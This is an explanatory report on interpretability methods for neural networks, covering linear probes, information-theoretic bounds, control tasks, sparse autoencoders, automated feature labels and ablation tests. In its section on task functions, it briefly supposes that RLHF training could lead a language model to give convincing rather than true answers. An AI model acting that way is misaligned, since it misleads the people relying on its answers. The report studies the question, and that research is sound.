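# How to tell what a neural network represents from the correlations that guide its behaviour

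## What it means for an internal state to represent something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Instead of writing those steps themselves, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the program's numbers until the outputs are good. They end up with a working system without knowing much about how it works. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Its findings are often claims about what something in a network represents, for example that one part of an image classifier represents curves, or that a pattern inside a language model represents the gender of a sentence's subject.

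Researchers use such claims to explain why a network succeeds or fails. Some also hope to detect when a language model is lying by comparing what it represents as true with what it outputs. Checking any such claim requires some idea of what representing is. Philosophers have worked on that problem since Franz Brentano raised it in its modern form in the nineteenth century, though they have mostly considered human and animal minds. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) uses the term "content question" for the question of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Philosophers still don't agree on the answer, but they agree more about its ingredients than one might expect.

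### Units, layers and directions

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain how a neural network works using an invented credit-scoring network, SmartCredit. It is made of units (or "neurons"), each of which takes in numbers, applies a mathematical function to them and passes on the result. The units are arranged in layers, and every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next. Each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight, which determines how much the number it carries counts. The last layer outputs a score between 1 and 1,000. To train SmartCredit, the programmers run it on millions of old case files, compare its score for each applicant with the score a human assessor once gave, and use an algorithm to make small changes to the weights that bring the two scores closer together. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, characterises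 any network by its architecture, its objective function (the formal measure of how well it does the task) and the learning rule that changes the weights to improve on that measure.

For a given input, each layer computes a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the network's internal state at that layer, also called an activation. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes such a list at each layer for every token.

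A list of *n* numbers is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is another list of *n* numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a weighted sum, which measures how far the state points in that direction. With three units, the state (2, 0, 1) has the value 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A single unit corresponds to a direction with a one in that unit's place and zeros everywhere else. Researchers care about directions because the early idea that each unit has one meaning did not hold up well as networks grew. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now suspect networks spread what they encode over many units at once, along directions almost at right angles to each other.

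Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a network as two functions in sequence. The upstream function maps an input *s* to an internal state *h*(*s*), and the downstream function maps *h*(*s*) to the output. In this simplest case, the input can affect the output only through *h*(*s*), so *h*(*s*) is the obvious place to look for a representation.

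Every number in a neural network can be read, but working out what the numbers mean is harder. In a story by Cappelen and Dever, an applicant called Lucie, whom SmartCredit has marked down, watches the calculation run. She points to a unit in the middle of the network with the value 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses anybody. The bank may well be right about that unit, but this is a claim about one particular network, and somebody would have to examine that network to find out.

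### A classifier that runs on snow

A hypothetical image classifier sorts pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies. It classifies 1,000 pictures, 500 of each animal. Snow appears in 450 of the wolf pictures and 50 of the husky pictures. One of the classifier's units is on exactly when the picture contains snow, and the classifier outputs "wolf" when that unit is on and "husky" when it is off.

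| | Snow: unit on, output "wolf" | No snow: unit off, output "husky" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf pictures | 450 (right) | 50 (wrong) | 500 |
| Husky pictures | 50 (wrong) | 450 (right) | 500 |

The classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. Someone who saw only that figure might think the classifier had learned what wolves look like.

This example is based on a real classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained badly for *Why Should I Trust You?*. They used 20 training images, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them right, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier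 to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same ten images with explanations showing which parts of each image had most influenced the prediction. After seeing these, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small, and the students saw only parts of pictures, not internal states. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people can discover that a classifier depends on snow, but it doesn't show which internal state carries that dependence or what the state represents. In its training pictures, snow also appeared with every wolf and never without one. In the invented version, 100 pictures have one without the other, and a researcher can use these to test whether a state responds to snow or to wolves.

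### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or numerical item that does the representing, and a content, which is the property, object or situation it represents. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. In the wolf classifier, the candidate vehicle is the unit, and its content might be snow, wolves or something else.

Philosophers routinely distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, but the interpretability literature often blurs the two, mainly through the word "feature". An online essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two well-known interpretability papers. One of them describes features as "connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but it also describes a unit as looking for the eyes and whiskers of a cat, which are in the outside world. Williams and colleagues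 make the same diagnosis and point out that the confusion obscures two separate research questions. One is which contents a model represents, such as whether an image classifier responds to dogs or only to fluffy-looking things. The other is where the vehicles are, such as whether single units or directions carry the content, and in which layer. A researcher could answer either question without making much progress on the other. It is safest to reserve "feature" for the vehicle side, meaning a unit or direction that a researcher treats as one candidate vehicle.

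Harding refines this by taking the vehicle to be the whole pattern of internal states that a part of the network goes through across a task's inputs, rather than its state on one occasion. The unit being on for one photograph is almost no evidence of its content, so we need to look at least at its behaviour over all 1,000.

### Two uses of the word "representation"

Machine learning researchers usually call any internal state of a network a "representation", without implying that it stands for anything. "The representation at layer 12" may mean only the numbers at that layer. Deep learning itself is also known as "representation learning".

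Philosophers use "represent" more narrowly. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes representations as entities inside a human, animal or artificial cognitive system that stand for other things, and that scientists posit to explain how the system manages a task. Harding expresses the link with explanation as a counterfactual, that the system would have failed at the task had it not represented the property. A state can also misrepresent what it stands for, and this can explain a failure. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it can only be true or false if an internal state can misrepresent a noun as a verb. This doesn't require the model as a whole to believe or understand anything,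 because the claim is about a component.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort uses of "represent" across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. At the loosest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be potentially useful for the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could readily use. The retina's output, for example, carries the information that a cat is in view, but a simple readout could pick it up only after much further processing in the brain. At the strictest level, the system must actually use the state. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and the loosest is enough for many purposes in computer science. They suggest "internal state" as a neutral term for something that may or may not be a representation. Explanations like the one about "waltzes"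 need the strictest sense, so this report uses "represent" in that sense from here on.

### Why correlation is too cheap

Correlation alone doesn't determine what a state represents, because every state correlates with a vast number of things. Suppose a unit is on when an image contains snow and off when it doesn't. The unit correlates perfectly with snow, but also with the activity of whichever units in the previous layer switch it on, and probably very well with pale pixels in the lower half of the image. It correlates fairly well with wolves. If no image in the dataset shows a giraffe, it also correlates perfectly with the property of containing snow or a giraffe.

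The same problem arises with brains. Poldrack notes that a picture of a landscape on a monitor strongly activates the primary visual cortex, and that on this evidence alone the area could be a detector of edges, scenes, or images on computer screens. Correlation is also symmetric, so if it were enough for representation, causes and effects would represent each other. Baker and colleagues observe that green leaves would then represent past sunlight.

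Shea gives three reasons why the strongest correlation doesn't settle what a neural state represents. First, a neural state usually correlates most strongly with the neural states that cause it or that it causes, and it is hardly ever about those. Second, a weak correlation can matter more than a strong one. A state that only slightly raises the probability of a predator nearby may still be what an animal relies on when its life is at stake. Third, an either-or condition is always at least as probable as each of its parts, so choosing the strongest correlation would tend to favour "eagle or crow" over "eagle".

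If a state's content is whatever the state correlates with, the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose an odd-looking fox sets off the state that dogs normally set off. On this view, the state meant "dog or odd-looking fox" all along, so it was right. The same reasoning applies to every other circumstance that ever produces the state. Baker and colleagues make a related point with two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the visual image. The person in the glasses reaches left for things on the right. But the statistical dependence between world and visual state is equally strong in both people, so a measure of information alone gives no reason to say that either misrepresents anything.

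### Content from success

An internal state correlates with many things. Several theories that disagree about much else hold that its content is determined by the correlations that help explain why the system succeeds at what it does.

The idea goes back at least to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s. His version, now called success semantics, holds roughly that the content of a belief is the condition under which the actions it leads to would succeed. In 1981 Fred Dretske applied the mathematical theory of communication to mental content. He later tied content to function, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating rather than everything it happens to indicate. Ruth Millikan focuses on the part of a system that uses the representation. When a bee returns to the hive and dances, other bees use the dance as a guide to nectar they cannot perceive. What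 the dance represents depends on how things must be for that use to succeed.

Shea draws on all these lines of thought, and his theory fits trained networks most readily. According to the part of his theory that deals with correlation, a component represents a condition when it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs its functions. Such a correlation is called an exploited correlation. Shea also requires the correlation to explain this directly, which matters most when two properties tend to occur together. Theories in this family disagree about whether the snow unit represents snow or wolves.

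Coelho Mollo and Millière make clear in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that using a correlation is not enough for representation. Smoke correlates with fire, but it represents fire for a system only if the system uses the smoke to guide what it does about fires. Even that doesn't make some uses correct and others mistaken. To explain the difference, they argue, a theory must appeal to history. Neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for their correlation with edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed at its function and misrepresents. Misrepresentation can also explain behaviour. In an example of Shea's, cells in a rat's hippocampus track where the animal is, and if their firing represents the wrong location, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food.

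### Task functions, and where a network gets them

This account must define success without presupposing content. It would be circular if success meant "acting on true representations". Shea instead defines success in terms of what he calls task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, meaning that the system came to produce it, or goes on producing it, because of the outcome's past consequences. The three stabilising processes Shea lists are natural selection, a contribution to the organism's own survival, and learning with feedback.

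Training a network can fairly be described as learning with feedback. The training objective scores each output, and the learning rule changes the weights to improve the score. For the wolf classifier, the stabilised outcome is the correct label, "wolf" for wolves and "husky" for huskies. Training rewarded correct labels, and it rewarded responding to snow only because that helped produce them. Harding remarks that task functions are easier to specify for machine-learning systems than for organisms, since engineers write the objective down, while biologists have to reconstruct one from evolutionary history.

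Modern language models are a less clear case, because pre-training optimises them to predict the next token in a vast body of text and later stages tune them on other objectives. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this difference affects what a model can represent. Predicting tokens successfully depends only on text, so in their view it does not by itself give the model a function that involves the world beyond text. They think reinforcement learning from human feedback is more likely to do so. In that procedure, people rank the model's answers by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A truthful answer has to match the facts, so they conclude that the model acquires the function of stating facts and misrepresents when it gets them wrong.

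The conclusion goes somewhat further than the described procedure supports. The last training step directly reinforces answers that are predicted to rank highly with raters. Where raters are reliable, these are mostly the true answers, but where a false answer looks convincing, training may stabilise the production of convincing answers. The word "truthfulness" in the raters' instructions does not settle whether a given model's task function is to produce true answers or convincing ones.

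A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as genuine learning because some research likens it to a temporary form of the usual weight adjustment. They therefore also count it as a source of short-lived functions. Harding thinks it is unclear whether in-context learning stabilises anything in the relevant sense. She also mentions selection among whole models, since less successful ones soon drop out of use.

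Harding avoids the difficulty by stipulating the task, which consists of a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A researcher then asks what a component represents relative to that task, whether or not anyone trained the model on it. This makes the question tractable, but the same component could represent one thing relative to next-token prediction and another relative to answering medical questions. A claim about what a component represents is therefore incomplete without a specified task.

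### Harding's three criteria

From this body of theory Harding extracts three criteria for saying that a pattern of internal states represents a property of the inputs:

- **Information.** The pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the state to misrepresent the property on some input.

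She offers these as building blocks that she expects defenders of different theories to combine in different ways, not as a new theory or as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. She chose them because researchers can turn them into experiments. Her own experiments all start with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the internal states. She then tests for use by removing the information the probe has found, and for misrepresentation by correcting that information in cases where the model went wrong.

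It also makes sense to test the criteria in order, because each is harder to test than the one before. Testing for information requires only a record of internal states, a set of labels and a way to measure the information. Testing for use requires an intervention, because a state can carry information that nothing downstream uses. The description of the wolf classifier specifies whether the network uses the information, but a real network comes with no such description.

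Misrepresentation, the third criterion, is the hardest to apply, because we can't call a state wrong without some view of what it represents. If the snow unit represents snow, it is right about all 1,000 pictures, and the classifier's 100 errors come from the step between snow and "wolf". If it represents wolves, the unit itself is wrong 100 times. A unit that represents snow can still meet the criterion, because it might activate for white sand in the next photograph even after tracking snow perfectly through these 1,000.

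## Measuring what an internal state correlates with

An internal state carries information about a property if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. Researchers look for such correlations either by choosing a property and checking whether they can recover it from the internal states, or by choosing a feature and searching for a property that correlates with it.

### Training a probe

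Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer carries information about parts of speech. She takes sentences in which each word is labelled as a noun, a verb and so on, runs the network on them, and records the layer's internal state for each word. She then trains a probe to predict the label from the recorded state, keeping the network's own weights fixed. Finally, she tests the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on, because a probe can fit its training examples without learning a pattern that holds for other sentences.

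Most probes are linear. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state for each label. It then converts these sums into probabilities. With two labels, this is equivalent to finding one direction in activation space and measuring how far the state lies along it.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), Diera and Scherp used linear probes to study relations between words. From WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, they drew 1,000 pairs of each of five kinds: synonyms, antonyms, pairs in which the second word is more general (dog, animal), pairs in which it is more specific (dog, beagle) and unrelated words. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected", and averaged the model's internal states over each sentence. They trained the probes on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest, with no word appearing in both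 sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering which words went with which label. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. At the best layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified 98% of the antonyms and 74% of the synonyms. In Pythia-70M, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, the figures were 68% and 49%. The smaller model's states may contain less information about these relations, or they may contain it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

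### From prediction errors to bits

Accuracy is hard to compare across properties, since a probe can reach 90% without effort if 90% of the words are nouns. Information theory offers a common scale. The uncertainty about a property *Z* before anyone looks at the state is its entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), which comes out in bits. A property with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the internal state *h* is known, and the mutual information is the difference between the two:

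*I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*)

Researchers can rarely calculate *H*(*Z*|*h*) directly, because they would need the true probability of each label given every possible state. A probe lets them put a ceiling on it. If the probe gives the correct label *z* a probability of *g*(*z*|*h*), its loss on that input is −log₂ *g*(*z*|*h*), which is large when the probability is small. The average of this loss over all inputs is the probe's expected cross-entropy. It splits into two parts:

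expected cross-entropy = *H*(*Z*|*h*) + the average of *D*(*p*‖*g*)

*D*(*p*‖*g*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities *g* are from the true probabilities *p* given the state. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the expected cross-entropy can never be lower than *H*(*Z*|*h*). It follows that

*I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − expected cross-entropy

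Harding uses this bound to make her information criterion testable. A pattern of internal states bears information about a property if someone can find a probe whose average loss on the test set is below some threshold.

In the wolf classifier, half of the 1,000 pictures contain snow, so the entropy of snow is 1 bit. The snow unit settles the matter completely, so it carries 1 bit about snow. Half of the pictures show wolves, so the entropy of that property is also 1 bit. When the unit is on, 90% of the pictures show wolves, and when it is off, 90% show huskies. The uncertainty that remains in either case is

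−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

and the unit therefore carries about 0.531 bits about wolves.

A probe gets the exact answer only if its probabilities are right. One that gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 whenever the unit is on, and "husky" 0.9 whenever it is off, has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits. If it gave 0.99 instead, it would still be correct on 90% of the pictures, but its cross-entropy would rise to about 0.677 bits and the bound would drop to 0.323 bits, even though the unit hadn't changed. So a poor result from a probe doesn't prove that information is absent. The figures also depend on the collection of pictures. If wolves and huskies appeared in snow equally often, the same unit would carry no information about wolves.

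### How powerful should the probe be?

If we judge probes only by the bound, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complicated it is. But a layer never contains more information about a property of the input than the input does, because the network computes the layer from the input. Consider four input units that are each on or off at random, and the property that an odd number of them are on. Together the units carry a full bit about this property. A linear probe trained on them learns to predict a probability of one half every time, because knowing any one unit doesn't change the probability of the property. A probe with several layers could learn to compute the property perfectly from the units, even if the network never computes it.

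*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe trained to tag parts of speech can learn that "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this that researchers still use. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random label, so "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could learn such labels, since they have nothing to do with language. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. Selectivity also differed between two layers of ELMo, an early language model,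 whose tagging accuracies were almost equal.

Critics accept the worry but doubt that control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up table with no learned parameters can solve a control task by returning a word's training label if the word occurred in training, and the most common label otherwise. If 10% of the test words were new and the most common label were wrong for 80% of those, the table would be right 92% of the time. A probe mainly needs to identify the word to do this task, and that depends on the internal state too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by running the control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods it compared, which shouldn't happen if control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorise. A layer that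 identifies words clearly could therefore get a low selectivity score without being any worse at encoding parts of speech.

A selective probe hasn't relied on memorised words, but it may still have computed the property from other information in the state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the network genuinely encodes the property. Its claim that low selectivity leaves the question open seems right.

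How well a probe performs, even a selective one, doesn't track how much the model's predictions depend on what the probe finds. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for 12 properties, including word frequency, part of speech and type of named entity, at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. For each probe, they calculated how sensitive the model's next-token loss was to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with random directions, and subtracted the result for a control task. Probe performance usually rose throughout training. Sensitivity often peaked and then fell, and for some properties rose again. The first clear peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger.

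Harding wants a probe to be a plausible stand-in for the way the network's later layers read the state. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, only linear probes qualify. More generally, she suggests using the least complex probes that reach a given level of success, though she regards the full specification as an open problem. In the wolf classifier, the last step only checks whether the snow unit is on, so a probe that makes the same check qualifies. The requirement is stricter near a network's output than near its input, because an early layer is followed by a lot of computation, and even a fairly elaborate probe might imitate some of it.

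### Starting from a feature

Probes can only find properties that someone has thought to test. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) make this objection to every method that uses a fixed list of concepts. One alternative is to start with a feature, run the network on a large set of texts or images, collect the inputs that activate the feature most, and look for what they have in common.

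Two well-known methods for image classifiers still depend on lists. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses images in which people have outlined and named the objects, materials and textures. It finds the regions of each image where a unit is strongly active and gives the unit the name whose outlines best overlap those regions. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. A researcher gathers examples of a concept, such as striped things, and trains a linear classifier to separate their internal states from those of random images. The concept activation vector is the direction that separates them. In the terms used here, it is the direction of a linear probe, so the method goes from a property to a vehicle, the reverse of network dissection.

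Single units are often poor starting points, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Many now use sparse autoencoders to find directions that are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the internal states of the first. Its encoder turns a state *h* into a longer list of numbers *f*, usually by taking weighted sums and setting the negative ones to zero:

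*f* = max(0, *W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

Its decoder then approximates the state from that list as *W*_d *f* + *b*_d. Training reduces the error in this approximation while keeping most entries in *f* at zero for any one input. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of *W*_d is its direction in activation space. The sparse autoencoders that Diera and Scherp used each had 32,768 features.

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trace the design of sparse autoencoders to the idea that networks encode concepts as directions, and encode more concepts than they have units. The directions then have to overlap, which causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once. Even if all of this is true, a given feature might match no human concept, and Liu and colleagues complain that nobody has a principled criterion for deciding when one does. They are promoting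 a rival method, but the complaint is fair, because a sparse autoencoder's training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and neither guarantees a feature that a person could name.

### Labels written by a language model

A single network can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers have used language models to label them. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL from text on which the neuron was strongly active. To score a label, they gave it to a language model along with new text and had the model predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. They add that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather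 than the quality of the label.

Later methods try to avoid labels that fit only the most extreme examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly a feature activates on them, with a separate bin for documents where it is inactive. A language model sees samples from all the bins and describes the feature in at most 20 words. To test the description, the method checks whether the model can use it to put other documents in the right bins.

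The choice of inactive examples matters just as much. If a feature responds only to the names of courts, the label "legal language" will still seem accurate when the active examples are contracts and the inactive ones are recipes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses two sets of inactive examples for each feature, up to 50 random texts and up to 50 on which a feature with a similar direction is active. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's on articles that neither used to write them.

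Feldhus and Kopf group the scoring methods into five families. In the first four, researchers use the label to predict the feature's activity, check whether the feature responds to inputs that fit the label and not to others, compare the label with a known correct one, or ask people to judge it. Most scores in use are correlational, but the fifth family measures a feature's effect on the model's output, for example by artificially increasing its activation to see whether the words expected from the label become more likely.

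### Features with several meanings

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) allowed a feature to have several labels instead of assuming that one was enough. For each feature, they took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of its activations, grouped them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model label each cluster. Earlier researchers had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but this method gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

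They scored each label by generating text that fitted it and comparing the feature's activation on this text with its activation on control text. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random text fitting the label activates the feature more than a random control text, so a useless label gets about 0.5. They compared their labels with OpenAI's single labels and with an output-based method, which describes a feature partly by the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

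| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | Gemma Scope autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Mean of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Output-based label | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Best of five labels from other features | 0.65 | – | – | – |

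Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first row, where their method does best on neurons, but picking the best of five labels raises the score by itself. When they gave GPT-2 XL neurons five labels belonging to other neurons, the best of the five scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single label. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is a real gain and the better measure of what the labels capture. The five labels' mean score of 0.65 suggests that a typical one is no better than a single label was.

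The output-based labels scored slightly higher on Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for a Google model. The confidence intervals overlap, at 0.49 to 0.67 for the output-based labels and 0.45 to 0.62 for the best of five, and both include 0.5. This is weak evidence for either method, and weak evidence that either labelled the features correctly. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than autoencoder features in their experiments, although sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features that are easier to interpret than neurons.

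### The same unit on another dataset

All of these labels depend on which texts or images the researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran a large dataset of sentences through BERT, chose a neuron in the last layer and found that the sentences that activated it most shared a clear pattern. When they repeated the procedure for the same neuron with another dataset, the pattern was inconsistent with the first. The same happened with directions that combined several neurons. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the result by describing the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated.

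Among pictures of wolves and huskies, those that activate the snow unit most strongly would mostly show wolves, so someone might label it "wolf". Among holiday photographs, they might show skiers. If the unit also responds to white sand, someone might choose yet another label from beach photographs. Each label would predict the unit's activity well on new pictures from the same dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice by drawing its examples from the Pile, a training corpus made up of many smaller datasets, and checking that each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of those datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text.

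Comparing the same text in two scripts is a stricter test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that a text in a non-Latin script and the same text spelled out in Latin letters activate largely different features. But romanised text may be unfamiliar to a model, so the paper uses Serbian, which people ordinarily write in both Cyrillic and Latin script. If a feature tracks meaning, its label should hold in both scripts.

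### Simple properties take up more room

Some distortions remain even with a wider dataset. Researchers often assume that whatever accounts for most of a layer's activity matters most to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks trained on tasks they had designed. In the first experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and was trained to compute two independent properties through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. By the end of training, both outputs were perfectly accurate on new examples.

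The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the final hidden layer's activity each property explained. The easy property explained far more than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it. When they plotted the layer's states along the two directions of greatest variation, the points fell into two clusters that matched the easy property exactly, with almost no sign of the hard one. When they kept only those two directions, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy property but was at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

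A property can have little effect on the variance of a network's internal state even when the state carries full information about it. Suppose the easy property shifts the state to either −5 or +5 along one direction, and the hard property shifts it to either −0.5 or +0.5 along another. The easy property accounts for 100 times as much variance, but without noise the state carries 1 bit of information about each. A probe could find both, but a researcher who looked only at the largest patterns of activity would conclude that the network did something much simpler than it does. Sparse autoencoders may also miss the hard property, since leaving out a feature that contributes little variance adds little to the reconstruction error.

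Part of the difference came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also took up less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The bias towards simple properties also appeared in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but it isn't universal. In one set of image experiments, an object's shape took up more of the variation than its colour in a type of network called a ResNet, although the network learned colour first. With dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, some common training algorithms produced a slight bias towards the hard property.

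The same bias can affect what a probe learns. A probe is a classifier trained on a network's internal states. Lampinen and colleagues trained probes on their finished networks, using a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. They then tested the probes on examples where only one of the properties predicted the label. When both had been weak predictors in training, the probes relied on them about equally, but when both had been strong predictors, the probes relied mostly on the easy one. If a researcher trains a probe to detect wolves on pictures where nearly every wolf stands in snow, the probe may well learn to detect snow instead, even if the network has also computed which animal is in the picture.

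## Testing whether the model acts on the correlation

An internal state can carry information that doesn't affect what the network does. Suppose one unit in a layer tracks whether a picture shows an indoor scene, but every connection leading out of that unit has a weight of zero. A probe could detect indoor scenes perfectly from this layer, but the network's output would be the same whatever the unit's value.

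In trained networks, information in a layer can go unused for less obvious reasons. An earlier layer may have used it and passed it on, or it may accompany other information that the network needs. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and others in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change an internal state while the network runs and see what happens to the output. They mostly remove a direction, add one, or swap in a value from another input. Adding and swapping can support stronger conclusions than removal, because researchers can predict what the output will change to, rather than only that it will get worse.

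### Removing a direction

To ablate a direction *v* of length one, a researcher subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The state (2, 0, 1) has the value 2 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), whose value along that direction is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

The researcher runs the network on ordinary inputs, makes this edit each time and measures how much worse the outputs get. If they get worse, the network was relying on something the edit destroyed, though not necessarily the property she had in mind, because almost any damage to a state will hurt performance.

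Harding therefore sets two conditions on the edit, which she writes as a function *a*. The "ablate condition" concerns the property *Z* that the researcher wants to remove. Every successful probe for *Z* that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers must become less certain:

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*)))

*H* is the entropy of the label probabilities that the probe *g* assigns for the input *s*. If the edit lowers the probability of "noun" from 0.95 to 0.6, the entropy rises. The condition covers every plausible probe because the information might survive in a form that one probe misses but the later layers still use.

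The "control condition" concerns every other property *Y*. Probes for *Y* must make almost the same predictions as before:

*D*(*g*_Y(*h*(*s*)) ‖ *g*_Y(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) ≈ 0

Harding says a system uses the information about *Z* on a given input if an edit that meets both conditions makes the system's output worse.

### Why it is hard to remove only one thing

The control condition is harder to meet, because the same numbers carry information about many properties. Suppose the later layers read whether a noun is singular along the direction (1, 0), and the tense of the verb along (0.6, 0.8). The state (2, 1) has the value 2 along both. Removing the first direction leaves (0, 1), which also reduces the value along the tense direction from 2 to 0.8. If the output gets worse, the cause could be the loss of either kind of information. Overlaps like this are unavoidable when a layer encodes more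 properties as directions than it has units.

In one of Harding's examples, BERT correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave" to fill the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher suspects that BERT represents which nouns are singular. She removes the information about grammatical number and finds that BERT now rates the two verbs about equally likely, as she predicted. But the edit may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject of the sentence, which could have had the same effect.

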